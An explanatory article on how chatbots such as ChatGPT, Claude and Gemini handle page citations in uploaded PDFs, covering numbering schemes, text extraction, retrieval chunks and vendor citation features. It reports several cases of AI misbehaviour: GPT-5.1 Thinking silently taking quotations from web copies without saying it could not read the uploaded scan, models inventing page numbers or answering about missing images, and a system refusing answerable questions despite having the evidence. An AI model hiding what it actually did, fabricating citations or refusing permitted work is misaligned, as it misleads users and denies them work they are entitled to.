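# How reliably chatbots cite pages and sources from uploaded documents

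## What counts as a correct page citation?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept uploaded files, and people use them to find a clause in a long contract or a result in a journal article, often needing the page as well as the answer. A page citation is a reference that directs the reader to one page, or a short range of pages, for one claim. Checking one is harder than it sounds because a page can have more than one page number, a page can discuss a subject without supporting the claim, and a chatbot can give the right answer but cite the wrong source or page.

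A chatbot is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. The model works from its training and from the text and images that the surrounding software passes to it, and does not open the user's file itself. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes one arrangement in which the software turns each page into an image and supplies the page's text alongside it.

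That text usually comes from the PDF's text layer, the machine-readable text stored in the file. A scan contains only pictures of the pages, so it has no text layer until optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the pictures to text and adds one. Some systems use retrieval, which means they search the document for passages that seem relevant to the question and give the model only those passages.

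### One page, several numbers

An imaginary article on free school breakfasts runs from page 217 to page 242 of a journal. A student downloads it as a PDF from a library database, which has added one cover sheet at the front, so the file has 27 pages. The finding that attendance rose by 3 percentage points is on printed page 224. That is the ninth page of the file, after the cover sheet and pages 217 to 223.

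The ninth page of a 27-page PDF might have the printed page number 224, which the publisher assigned and other scholars will cite. Its page index is 9, its position in the file when the cover sheet counts as page 1. It may also have a page label, an optional entry in the PDF that sets the number that a PDF viewer displays. If someone has set the labels correctly, typing 224 into the viewer opens the right page. Without labels, typing 224 won't work because the file has only 27 pages.

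Wyatt (2024) explains in *PDF-UX*, an article for the PDF Association, the format's industry body, that PDFs count pages internally from 0. Software that reports this raw count would identify the same page as page 8. Wyatt writes that people can be confused too, because a reader told to "see page 12" may go to the twelfth page of the file or to the page with 12 in its footer. He quotes a rule from the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit that requires whoever files a document to make sure the number a reader types into the viewer matches the number displayed.

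### Why scholars and lawyers need the page

Scholars cite a page so that someone else can find the passage and judge it. MLA style, common in the humanities, puts the author's surname and the page number in the text. Harvard's student guide to the style, *In-Text Citations*, recommends the PDF of an article over the web version because the PDF has stable page numbers. It also tells students not to count pages themselves, since another reader may print or view the document differently. The same objection applies to the page index. A copy of the breakfast article from the journal's own site might have no cover sheet, which would put the attendance figure on page 8 of the file but still on printed page 224.

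APA style, which psychologists and many social scientists use, requires page numbers only for direct quotations and references to a specific part of a source, such as a table, according to *APA--Page Numbers* in The Mayfield Handbook of Technical & Scientific Writing.

Lawyers call the exact reference a pinpoint. According to CAUL-CBUA's *Pinpoints*, a chapter in a Canadian textbook on legal citation, it identifies the part of a source that the writer relied on and lets the reader find it quickly. Practice rules from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania require pinpoints, using either the page of the printed law reports or the "star" pages that legal databases mark with an asterisk. In one opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina faulted a plaintiff for citing whole documents. One exhibit contained forty-nine pages of letters,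 computer notes and emails, and the plaintiff did not indicate where in it the evidence was. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it cites an article's full page range, such as "pages 217 to 242", for a claim. The range includes the claim, but the reader still has to search the whole article.

The correct page number depends on the document. For the breakfast article, it is the printed one. The North Carolina court referred to the exhibit as pages 1 to 49 of the filed document, which is sensible for a bundle of emails that no publisher numbered. Some journals have no page numbers to cite. Marist's *How do I cite a journal article that only has an article number*, a library guide, explains that many online journals now give each article a single number. The pages in their PDFs are still numbered from 1, but those are not official page numbers, and the guide tells students to leave them out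 of citations.

### Six ways to miss

To write a footnote, the student asks the chatbot where the article reports the rise in attendance. The correct answer is page 224, and the chatbot can get it wrong in six ways.

| Outcome | The chatbot's reply | What the student finds |
|---|---|---|
| It declines | No page number | 26 pages to search |
| Wrong numbering | "Page 9" | The claim, but only by counting through the file |
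| Page without the claim | "Page 231" | A passage about the cost of the meals |
| Right subject, no support | "Page 219" | A remark that schools hope breakfasts will improve attendance |
| Wrong document | Page 12 of another uploaded article | A study of test scores |
| Nonexistent quotation or source | A sentence in quotation marks, "page 224" | No such sentence anywhere in the article |

Declining to give a page number is sometimes the right response. If the software passed the model a few paragraphs with no page information, any number would be a guess. If an article has only an article number, "there is no official page number" is the correct answer.

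A chatbot that cites a page under the wrong numbering has still located the passage. In this example the student will probably notice the error, because an article that starts on page 217 has no page 9. The error is harder to notice when the printed page numbers are low. If the journal had printed the article on pages 5 to 30, with the same cover sheet, "page 9" could mean the page with 9 at the foot or the ninth page of the file, which has 12 at the foot. Both pages exist, so the student couldn't tell from the reply which one to open.

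A citation to a page that is on the subject but does not support the claim is harder to catch than a citation to an unrelated page, because a quick look seems to confirm it. A page may also support only part of a claim. For example, a chatbot might write that attendance rose by 3 points, mainly among the youngest pupils, and cite page 224, which gives the 3 points but never mentions age. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that checks page citations, counts this as an error because the page must support the whole claim. A citation also fails if the chatbot changes a figure. If it writes that attendance rose by 5 points and cites page 224, it sends the reader to the right page but misreports the figure there.

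A chatbot can credit the wrong document even when the user uploads only one. Articles summarise earlier work, so if page 220 describes someone else's experiment in Norway, a chatbot may cite the correct page but credit the result to the article itself.

A reader who looks for an invented quotation or source will not find it. Qian and colleagues sort bad citations by whether the document supports the claim somewhere else. If it does, correcting the page number fixes the citation; otherwise, the claim must be removed. They consider a fabricated claim with a plausible citation more dangerous than an uncited claim, because readers are more likely to trust it, and they note that courts have sanctioned attorneys for filing authorities that AI made up.

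### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A single accuracy score is not enough when a chatbot can decline to give a page. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions, gives a page for 60 and declines the other 40. If 54 of its pages are right, its accuracy is 90 percent on the pages it gave and 54 percent on all the questions, and both figures are valid. A user who can search the file without help may prefer this chatbot to one that always gives a page and is right 70 times, while a user who needs a page for every claim may not.

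Which page number is correct depends on who writes the answer key. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. Models had to answer each question and draw a box around the evidence on the page. They had to count pages from 1 and ignore the original page numbers. Under such a key, "9" is right for the breakfast article and "224" is wrong, but a journal editor would mark them the other way round. A high score therefore shows that a model can find the page, but not that it can supply the right number for a footnote.

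A test can also merge different kinds of failure. Ma and colleagues grouped correct answers that had no box with correct answers that had a box on the wrong page. That is reasonable for a test in which every answer must have a citation, but for the student, a missing reference and a misleading one are different problems.

Even the key can be wrong, because evidence often appears more than once. If the conclusion of the breakfast article repeats the attendance figure on page 241, a citation to that page supports the claim but would be marked wrong under a key that lists only page 224. Qian and colleagues found such cases even after they widened their key with a text search, which added 505 evidence pages for 2,058 questions. An automatic comparison with the wider key flagged 2,468 citations as errors. Two people reviewed the disputed cases and agreed that in 450 of them the cited page did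 support the claim. A score that only compares page numbers can therefore understate a chatbot's accuracy.

### A true answer and a supported citation

A citation is supported when the cited page backs the claim, whether or not the claim is true. If the breakfast article contains a miscalculation and the real rise was 1 point, "3 points, page 224" is still a correct citation. Conversely, a chatbot can state the 3-point rise correctly but wrongly cite page 231, perhaps because the result came from the model's training data rather than the file.

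Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a correct answer came with a wrong citation. The question asked for the hourly rates of two roles in each of a contract's five optional one-year extensions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, gave all ten rates correctly, rising from $170 to $194 for the technical lead and from $147 to $167 for the programmer. But as evidence it drew a box around a different price table, in which the first-year figure was $145. Anyone grading the answer alone would have given it full marks, even though a client who opened the cited table would have seen prices that contradicted it.

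Ma and colleagues use the term attribution hallucination for a correct answer with the wrong evidence. Their main score, strict attributed accuracy, gives credit only when the answer and the citation are both good. Boxes around the evidence are a stricter test than page numbers, because two tables can share a page and a citation to that page would pass even if the model had read the wrong table.

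A chatbot can cite the correct source and still give a wrong answer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, that had learned to name documents from memory instead of reading an uploaded file. In 6.2 percent of the examples, it named the correct document but gave an incorrect answer. In another 7 percent, it named a document that supported the answer but was not the one listed in the answer key.

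### Page recall and citation precision

One measure counts the pages a chatbot misses, and another counts the references it gets wrong. Both need a list of evidence pages, which are the pages a test's makers have marked as supporting an answer. Ma and colleagues made their list by hiding pieces of evidence one at a time. If a strong model could no longer answer, they counted the hidden piece as crucial and added its page to the list.

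Page recall is the share of evidence pages that the chatbot's citations include. Citation precision is the share of citations whose cited page supports the claim.

Say the student asks for the four main findings of the breakfast article, which are on printed pages 221, 224, 230 and 238. The chatbot replies with five claims and cites pages 221, 224, 224, 227 and 240. The student checks all five citations and finds that the ones to 221 and 224 are correct, but the ones to 227 and 240 are not. Three of the five citations are correct, so citation precision is 60 percent. The reply cites two of the four evidence pages, so page recall is 50 percent.

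A poor reply can still score high on either precision or page recall. A chatbot that reported one finding and cited page 224 for it would have a precision of 100 percent and a page recall of 25 percent. If it cited each of the 26 pages separately for that finding, it would have perfect page recall for the finding but a precision of about 4 percent. Page recall also doesn't measure whether pages are matched to the right claims, so a chatbot that cited all four evidence pages, each for the wrong finding, would have a page recall of 100 percent and a precision of zero.

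Researchers don't all define recall and precision the same way. *Cite Pretrain* defines recall as the share of claims that are fully supported, and doesn't use a list of pages to calculate it. Ma and colleagues calculate precision from boxes, so a model can score badly on it while citing the right pages.

Removing claims can also raise precision. If software cut the student's five claims down to one of the three correct ones, precision would rise from 60 to 100 percent, but two correct findings would be lost. Qian and colleagues therefore report precision together with retention, the share of correct claims that survive the repair, which is one in three here.

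## What does a chatbot see of an uploaded PDF, and where does its page number come from?

When the student uploads the breakfast article, software prepares the file before the model receives any of it. The software may extract the text, turn the pages into pictures, or cut the text into pieces and pass only a few to the model. The reply can give a reliable page number only if this preparation kept track of the pages. Its reliability also depends on whether the model writes the number itself or software looks it up.

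Most people use AI models through a consumer app, such as ChatGPT or the Claude and Gemini apps. Developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send files and questions to the model. A company's app and API can handle the same PDF differently, so a statement about one may not hold for the other.

### Text extraction

A PDF stores its contents page by page, so the software that extracts the text can tell where each page begins. It doesn't always pass that information to the model. If it joins all 27 pages of the breakfast article into one long text, the model's only clues to the page boundaries are the headers, footers and page numbers that the publisher printed.

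Those clues often survive because a simple extractor keeps headers along with the other text, but they can be confusing. In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API*, a thread that the user axelrothing started on OpenAI's developer forum, another developer posted a passage that OpenAI's software had extracted from a cancer journal. The header "Cancers 2021, 13, 3501 8 of 11" appears mid-passage, between the end of one section and the heading of the next. The journal prints this header at the top of the page, so the text before it comes from page 7 and the text after it from page 8. A model that received only this passage could easily cite page 8 for all of it.

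Some extraction methods keep more of a document's structure. Noe, Breier and Nuredini (2025), in *Reliable Information Retrieval With LLMs*, built five systems for answering questions about German insurance documents. The simplest gave the model plain text, which had lost much of that structure. The next used OCR to convert each PDF to Markdown, a text format that marks headings with symbols. This conversion also preserved the page breaks.

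### Page images

If the software sends a picture of each page, it preserves the page boundaries and the original positions of headers and footers. Claude's API sends these pictures together with the extracted text. OpenAI's API did the same in November 2026 for models that can process images, according to its developer guide *File inputs*. In September 2026, Google said its Gemini API read PDFs of up to 1,000 pages with "native vision".

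With page images, the model can see 224 printed at the foot of the page that reports the attendance figure. It can also tell that this is the ninth image if it counts correctly. Software could make counting unnecessary by labelling each image with its page index, but neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's specifies whether the company's software does this.

Small page numbers may be hard to read in a low-quality image. OpenAI lets developers choose between low and high detail for page images, and recommends high detail for small print. The default is high detail for GPT-5.6 and later models, and low for earlier ones. The setting doesn't affect the extracted text, so a footer illegible in the image may still reach the model as text.

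The same model can receive different input when a developer reaches it through another company. Amazon sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that one of Bedrock's interfaces, Converse, sent Claude only the extracted text, without images, unless the developer turned on citations. A three-page PDF used about 1,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process) as text alone, compared with about 7,000 with the images included.

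OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, uses a model's own PDF processing when available and otherwise converts the file itself. One of its options, OCR, passes on all the text it extracts but at most eight of the PDF's images.

### Scans

A text extractor can't recover anything from a scan without a text layer, and the user may get no warning. A model that receives page images can read the scan directly, or OCR software can supply the missing text. OCR processes each page as a separate image, so it can keep the page boundaries, and it usually captures headers and footers. Whether the model receives the boundaries depends on how the software joins the pages. OCR can also misread a digit in a page number, which matters more than an error in most words because the reader can't correct it from context.

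### Chunks for retrieval

Before retrieval software can search a document, it cuts the text into chunks, often of a fixed length. OpenAI's chunks are 800 tokens long by default, and each shares 400 tokens with the next, according to its developer reference page *Vector Stores*. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate a claim from its explanation. Google's system also cuts files into chunks automatically, and developers can set the chunk size and overlap, according to Google's *File search*.

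Fixed-length chunks don't follow page boundaries, and the less text a page holds, the more often a chunk will cross one. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a guide to the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages. If every page held that average of about 640 tokens, an 800-token chunk would always cross a page boundary, and a single page number could not describe all of it.

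Anthropic's estimate for PDFs is much higher, at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page. A new chunk starts every 400 tokens, so five start on a 2,000-token page. Only two of them include the page number at the foot. The other three reach the model without a page number unless the software stored it separately.

### The model writes a number

The simplest way to get a page number is to ask the model for one, which it then writes like any other word in its reply. For the breakfast article, it might copy 224 from the page image, count the images and write 9, pick up a number near the finding in the extracted text, or make one up. The reader can't tell which it did, and unless a developer adds a check, nothing guarantees that the page exists or contains the claim.

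OpenAI's guide to file inputs explains how a PDF reaches the model but does not describe page citations in the response. Developers who send a PDF this way have to ask the model for page numbers or build a citation system themselves.

In *PDF Citations through the API*, a thread on Google's developer forum from the time of Gemini 2.5, a developer reported that Gemini confused "logical and displayed page numbers" when asked to return page numbers. The logical number is the page's position in the file, and the displayed number is the one shown on the page. This is a single complaint about an old model, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs today.

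In May 2026, Anthropic told developers to use the page numbers shown in a PDF viewer when they ask about particular pages. *Upload files to Claude*, Anthropic's help page for the consumer app, gave the same advice in November 2026 and added that users should not use the numbers printed on the document. If printed page 224 is the ninth page of a PDF without page labels, a student who wants a summary of it should therefore ask for page 9. Anthropic doesn't say which numbering Claude will use in its answers.

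The guide to ChatGPT Enterprise suggests a way to make answers traceable without page numbers. Its sample instructions, in a copy from June 2026, tell the model to give the section number, the section title and the exact text behind the answer. Section titles and sentences are part of the text, so they can survive extraction even when page boundaries are lost, and a reader can search the PDF for the quoted sentence. However, the model writes the quotation itself and may get it wrong.

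### The model copies a marker

A developer can also insert page markers into the text before the model receives it. For example, the developer could put "page-9" above the text of the ninth page and instruct the model to add that marker after any claim it takes from there. The model then only has to copy the marker instead of working out which page the text came from.

In a November 2026 guide to citation formatting, OpenAI recommends a method for citing documents, blocks of text and ranges of lines. The software gives each piece of text a fixed identifier, which the model writes between special characters in its reply. The software then replaces the identifier with a link. The guide doesn't list pages as a unit, but a developer could treat each page as a block.

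OpenAI considers blocks the best choice for most systems, because citing a whole document is not very precise and line ranges are harder for the model. It also advises developers to let the model write only the identifier and leave the exact location to the software, because asking for both too early tends to cause formatting errors. An unfamiliar citation format can also cause errors, especially when the model is set to do little reasoning or the task is complex.

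Markers let software detect citations to nonexistent pages. If the breakfast article has 27 pages and the model writes "page-31", the software can reject it. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model never to invent identifiers, but the model may not follow them, so the software still needs to check. This check can't catch a citation to the wrong existing page, such as "page-16" instead of "page-9", because the identifier is valid.

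The insurance study gives some evidence that explicit page numbers help. Noe and colleagues tested their systems on 15 documents and 60 questions, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Preserving the page breaks was not enough. The Markdown system did not score significantly better than the plain-text one on a combined measure of page numbers and headings, and its quotations were more often missing from the page it cited. Some of those failures may have been false alarms, because the checker required exact matches and the conversion to Markdown introduced formatting errors.

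The combined score improved when the software retrieved three relevant sections instead of sending the whole document. It improved again when the software cut the text at its headings and gave the model the page numbers and headings as separate information. Noe and colleagues credit both the added information and the better retrieval, but they changed the two together, so we can't tell from their results how much the page numbers contributed.

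### Retrieval software attaches the page

Software can also store the page number with each chunk when it first processes the document. *Building and Evaluating a Document-Grounded QA System*, De Faveri's University of Bologna thesis from the 2025–26 academic year, describes a system that does this for academic papers. The system extracts the text page by page, cuts it into overlapping chunks, and stores each chunk with its source name and page number. When a user asks a question, the system gives the model the five chunks most similar to the question.

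If the software recorded the pages correctly, each chunk is labeled with the page it came from, even if the publisher printed no number there. But the chunk may not support the answer. Suppose the student asks about attendance and the search returns chunks from five pages, only one of which has the 3-point rise. A list of all five pages would accurately record what the model received, but it would be a poor citation. If the search missed the right page, no page on the list would support the claim.

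On May 5, 2026, Google added page citations to File Search, the retrieval tool in the Gemini API (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026, *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*). The tool records a page number for every piece of information it indexes, according to TechWyse's news report *Google Expands Gemini API File Search With Multimodal Retrieval, Custom Metadata Filters*. Developers can use the number to send a reader to the right place in the document. One participant in the earlier forum thread had written that the Gemini API had no PDF citations, but that is no longer true for files in File Search.

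OpenAI's retrieval tool, also called file search, cites the file but not the page. In the sample response in OpenAI's guide (copy from November 2026), each citation contains its type, the file's name and identifier, and a number called the index, but no page field.

The index is the place in the answer where the citation belongs, as an OpenAI engineer confirmed when axelrothing asked what it meant. It is easy to mistake for a page number, since its values in the sample are 992 and 1176. The developer with the cancer article then reported that the search had returned 20 passages and the answer had three citations, all to the same PDF. Nothing in the citations showed which passage each one referred to.

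A developer who needs page numbers from OpenAI's file search could split the PDF into single-page files before uploading them. A citation to "breakfast-page-9.pdf" would then identify the page. But a sentence or table that continues onto the next page would end up in two files.

### Anthropic's structured citations

A structured citation is data that the software attaches to the answer, separate from the model's own words. Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer guide to the API feature of that name, describes how the feature worked in May 2026. When a developer sends a PDF with citations turned on, Anthropic's software extracts the text and divides it into sentences. Claude can then cite one or more consecutive sentences.

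As it answers, Claude writes its citations in a compact standard format. The software converts each one into a location in the file and copies out the text found there. The reply arrives in blocks, and a block that makes a claim can have one or more citations attached. For the attendance finding, a citation might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `cited_text` | "Attendance rose by 3 percentage points." | The sentence, copied from the extracted text |
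| `document_index` | 0 | The first document in the request, counting from 0 |
| `document_title` | "School breakfasts" | An optional title from the developer |
| `start_page_number` | 9 | The first page of the cited text, counting from 1 |
| `end_page_number` | 10 | The page after the last page of the cited text |

The citation covers only page 9, because the end page is excluded. If the sentence continued onto page 10, the numbers would be 9 and 11. A developer who displayed the two fields as an ordinary range would send readers to "pages 9–10" for a sentence that is entirely on page 9. The numbers give the page's position in the PDF, so the citation doesn't contain the printed page number, 224.

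Amazon's documentation is less explicit. AWS's *DocumentPageLocation*, a reference page for Bedrock, describes the equivalent field as the "ending page number" of the cited content, without specifying whether the cited range includes that page. It also allows 0 as a starting page, whereas Anthropic counts from 1. A developer using both services would have to test a passage whose location is known to be sure.

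Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a tutorial with working code, applies the feature to a PDF of a research paper on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised the paper with five citations. Four refer to page 1 and one to page 15. The four have a start page of 1 and an end page of 2, because the end page is not included in the range. The quoted text contains line breaks from the PDF and stray characters where the paper had split a word between two lines. An app has to clean these up before it shows the quotation to a reader. Some sentences in the summary, such as one introducing the method's two phases, have no citation.

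Anthropic guarantees that citations contain valid pointers to the documents the developer provided. The software copies the quotation in the `cited_text` field from the file, so the model can't invent it. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's prose. In a sample response in the guide, the words "Information from page 5 states that" appear as ordinary text, just before a claim with a structured citation to page 5. Only the page number in the citation comes from the software, so the citation would still be valid if the prose said page 6.

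The feature can cite only text. If Claude reads a number from a bar chart, it can use the number but can't cite the chart, though it could cite a caption or sentence that repeats the number. It also can't cite a scan without a text layer, even though it can read the page images. A student who uploaded a scan of the breakfast article might therefore get a correct answer with no structured citation, and any page number in it would come from the model's own text rather than the citation feature.

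Developers can also supply their own chunks instead of a PDF. Claude then cites a chunk by its position in the list, counting from 0, and the developer's software has to record which page each chunk came from. Some developers need replies in a fixed data format, for example to fill in a database. Anthropic's structured outputs feature enforces such a format, but the API rejects requests that combine it with citations. Developers who give up citations may have to ask the model to write the page number itself.

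### A valid pointer can still be wrong

A pointer is valid if it leads to real text in the file, even if that text doesn't support the claim. Claude could quote the hopeful remark on page 219 exactly, with the right page number, as evidence that attendance rose. It could also cite the correct sentence on page 224 and still misstate the figure.

Structured citations make these errors easier to catch because the reader can compare the claim with the quoted sentence, often without opening the PDF. But a single sentence may not show whether a finding is the article's own or comes from an earlier study, so the reader may still have to check the surrounding text.

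Anthropic's evidence that the feature improves accuracy is limited. Its launch announcement (Anthropic, 2025) quotes the chief executive of Endex, a company that uses Claude for financial research, who reported that citations had reduced "source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%" and increased references per response by 20 percent. This is a customer's testimonial in the seller's own announcement. It doesn't give the number of answers Endex checked or define a source hallucination, and it combines invented sources with formatting problems. A fall to zero in invalid pointers is plausible because the feature prevents them by design, but the testimonial doesn't show that every cited passage supported its claim.

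Anthropic also reported that, in its internal tests, the feature outperformed most citation systems developers had built themselves, with "recall accuracy" at best 15 percent higher. The announcement dates from June 2025, when the feature was available for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both since replaced.

### The consumer apps

In November 2026, the Claude app could analyse both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages. It processed only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, and rejected anything longer. In a 120-page report, Claude would therefore not see where the page numbers were printed, and would have to rely on whatever the text extraction had kept.

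Anthropic suggests dividing large documents into smaller sections. Splitting the report into two 60-page files would make each short enough for visual analysis, but page 1 of the second file would be page 61 of the original. A user who forgot to add 60 to a page number cited from the second file would look in the wrong place. The help page does not mention structured citations, so app users can't assume that the guarantee for developers applies to them.

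How ChatGPT treats a PDF depends on where the user puts it. According to OpenAI's December 2026 help page *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can analyse both text and images in a PDF attached to a chat, but may leave out the images if the PDF is saved as a project file or as background knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT. This changed recently. In a June 2026 copy of an older help page, OpenAI still stated that only ChatGPT Enterprise could use the images in PDFs and that all other plans discarded them.

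How much of a PDF the model sees directly also depends on the file's length. In June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise could put up to 110,000 tokens from uploaded documents directly into the model's input, or about 170 pages of text at OpenAI's rate of 640 tokens a page. If a single document was longer than that, the model received the beginning directly and could reach the rest only through search. With a 500-page report, the model would have page 40 as part of a continuous text but would see only the chunks of page 400 that the search returned.

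When a user uploaded several documents, ChatGPT Enterprise divided the first 55,000 tokens equally among them and another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document remained. If a lawyer uploaded two contracts of 60,000 and 140,000 tokens, the model would receive about 40,000 tokens of the shorter contract and 70,000 of the longer one. A third of the shorter contract would be available only through search, although ChatGPT could have included all of it if the lawyer had uploaded it alone. OpenAI warned that these details could change without notice.

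According to OpenAI's December help page, ChatGPT can find references to a topic in a file and extract quotes, but the help page does not describe page citations. In a release note about files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, OpenAI says users can preview a file beside the chat and "follow citations back to the source", which could mean a link to the file or to a particular page.

In 2025, the Gemini app linked to pages of an uploaded PDF in answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer who started the thread on PDF citations had noticed these links and wanted the same feature in the API. Another participant, who was from outside Google, thought that Google's servers probably processed the PDF first and gave the model a list of its pages. If that guess is right, the app was using a form of page marker.

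Google also offers NotebookLM, an app for asking questions about a collection of uploaded sources. It gained inline citations in June 2024, and clicking one opens the relevant passage in the source. A reader can check the claim there, but someone writing a footnote still has to find the page number.

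## Why do chatbots sometimes decline to give page numbers?

There are four likely reasons a chatbot declines to give a page number. The model may have received no page numbers, it may have been unable to read the file, a rule may limit how much it can quote, or it may be too cautious to cite a page number it has. The reply alone often doesn't show which reason applies, because the model may have no information about how the software processed the file beforehand.

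There seems to be no published measurement of how often chatbots decline to give page numbers, or how often each reason applies. Complaints on vendors' forums are more often about wrong pages than refusals. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether models decline to answer questions about documents and images.

### The model received no page numbers

If the software has removed the page boundaries and the text contains no printed page numbers, the chatbot should decline to give one. Earlier versions of ChatGPT often gave a number anyway. In *PDF page identification errors with file search on assistants v2 api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using GPT-4o complained of consistently wrong answers to simple questions such as which table was on page 4. Another developer replied that this was normal because the extracted text had no page information.

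A developer called platypus found that GPT-4 gave correct answers with invented page numbers. In *Obtaining correct PDF page number in the response using GPTs*, platypus describes testing two versions of a three-page PDF with numbered pages, one with selectable text and one made entirely of images. ChatGPT displayed the pages in the right order as it analysed them, but the page numbers in its answers were always wrong. The only instruction that helped was to treat each page as an image, after which ChatGPT could give the number printed in the header or footer. This was one person's experiment with a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

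Some tools cite the document without giving the page. In *Page numbers for PDFs*, a post on Microsoft's forum, jasonbrome-xpv (2024) asked how to get page references from Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, because its citations always pointed to the entire file. Another user suggested asking Copilot for the page, provided the pages were numbered. That could work if the model received the page numbers, but otherwise Copilot may guess.

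The student can test whether a chatbot has the page numbers by picking three distinctive sentences from different parts of the article and asking which page each is on. Three correct answers would suggest that it has the page numbers and refused for some other reason. If it can repeat the sentences but not give their pages, it probably has the text without the page numbers. In that case, asking for the exact sentence and searching the PDF for it is safer than pressing the chatbot for a number.

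### The chatbot could not read the file

A chatbot that can't read a file should say so, since the user can often fix the problem. In an online discussion in late 2025, several people compared what ChatGPT 5.1 did when it failed to read a PDF. The file was a scan of a *Harper's* article by Sam Adams about a dispute inside the CIA over enemy troop numbers in Vietnam, and it had no text layer.

After one user complained of hallucinations, another tried a scanned article with ChatGPT's default setting and then with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. ChatGPT didn't mention either time that it couldn't read the scan. The Thinking model gave a very short quotation, so the user asked for a longer one and looked at the model's reasoning. The model had tried to run OCR on the scan and failed. It had then searched the web for another copy and found an excerpt of about 200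 words, but a redirect loop kept it from opening the full text. It eventually gave another short quotation.

Both quotations appeared in the uploaded article, but ChatGPT had taken them from copies on the web. The user discovered this only by reading ChatGPT's reasoning. A page number from one of those copies might not have matched the uploaded scan.

The user thought ChatGPT was right to look for the text elsewhere when it couldn't read the PDF, but should have reported the problem first. Another participant, who worked on making models more honest and could send feedback inside OpenAI, agreed that the model should have given a warning. A third doubted that OpenAI would do more than patch this one case. The second participant replied that patches would not be enough to make models honest about what they had and hadn't done.

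That participant also tried the PDF in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. ChatGPT produced a quotation from a general about keeping the troop numbers under 300,000. Codex produced a longer passage and placed it around pages 4 to 5. The participant hadn't checked whether either was real, and said part of the problem was that they seemed plausible. Someone else pointed out that Chrome on a Mac runs OCR on scans automatically, so an ordinary search would have worked.

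Chrome's OCR can also mislead a user checking whether a PDF has a text layer, because a search may work in the browser even though the file contains no text for a chatbot to extract. Searching in a viewer that doesn't run OCR is a better test. If that search doesn't find a word that is plainly visible on the page, the file needs OCR before the user uploads it again.

A chatbot may also have read only part of a file, particularly a long one. The student can check by asking for a detail from the last few pages, with web search turned off so that the chatbot can't find it elsewhere. If the chatbot can answer questions about the beginning but not the end, it should decline to give page numbers for the part it hasn't seen and say where its text stops.

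### A rule limits quotation

In its reasoning during the same exchange, GPT-5.1 applied a 25-word limit first to each quotation, then to all quotations from one source combined. The user thought it was "crazy" to apply such a limit to documents that users had uploaded themselves.

The exchange doesn't show what OpenAI's rule was. A model can misstate its instructions, and this one had taken its text from the web, so it may have been applying a limit meant for web pages. Users can see the effect of such a limit when a chatbot keeps returning fragments no matter how clearly they ask for a full paragraph.

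A limit on quotation is no reason to withhold a page number, because the number reproduces none of the author's text. If anything, the page matters more when the quotation is short. A student who is refused a page number can ask again for the page and only the first five words of the passage. If the chatbot then answers, it probably declined the first time because the requested quotation was too long.

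### The model is too cautious

A model can also refuse when it has the evidence it needs. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested several systems on 245 policy reports from Korean regions. They wrote 100 questions, 90 of which were answerable from the reports. The simplest system retrieved passages and gave them to a model with a strict instruction to refuse if the evidence was missing. In each run it refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions, and in about half of those cases it had retrieved the evidence. The strict instruction probably contributed. In these cases the system refused to answer at all, so the rate for page numbers alone could be quite different.

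The same caution was useful on the ten unanswerable questions, which the simple system refused to answer. The more elaborate system that Khoeurn and colleagues built often acknowledged that evidence was missing, but then supplied related or speculative information. A chatbot that hedged this way about a page might say that it couldn't see the page numbers but the finding was probably on page 8, and the student could easily put that guess in a footnote.

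A chatbot should not decline to give a page number when the page is available. A student can paste the sentence into the chat and ask which page it is on, or name the section that contains it. If the chatbot then gives the correct page, it was probably too cautious the first time. The student still has to open the page to check, because a chatbot may invent a number when asked again.

### Answering about material that isn't there

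Chatbots can also fail in the opposite way, by answering when the material is missing. OpenAI tested for this in 2025 by deleting all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asking the questions anyway. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5* that its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5, the next model.

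OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company gave GPT-5 training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives much higher rates for the next two versions, although the prompts may have differed from those in the August test.

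| Model | Published | Answered despite the missing image |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | August 2025 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | About 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, lenient output rules | December 2025 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, strict output rules | December 2025 | 88.8% |

OpenAI found that strict instructions such as "Only output an integer" were partly why GPT-5.2 so often answered questions about missing images. The model followed the format instead of explaining that there was no image. A user who writes "reply with the page number only" creates the same conflict. Leaving room for an explanation is better, but GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions under the lenient rules.

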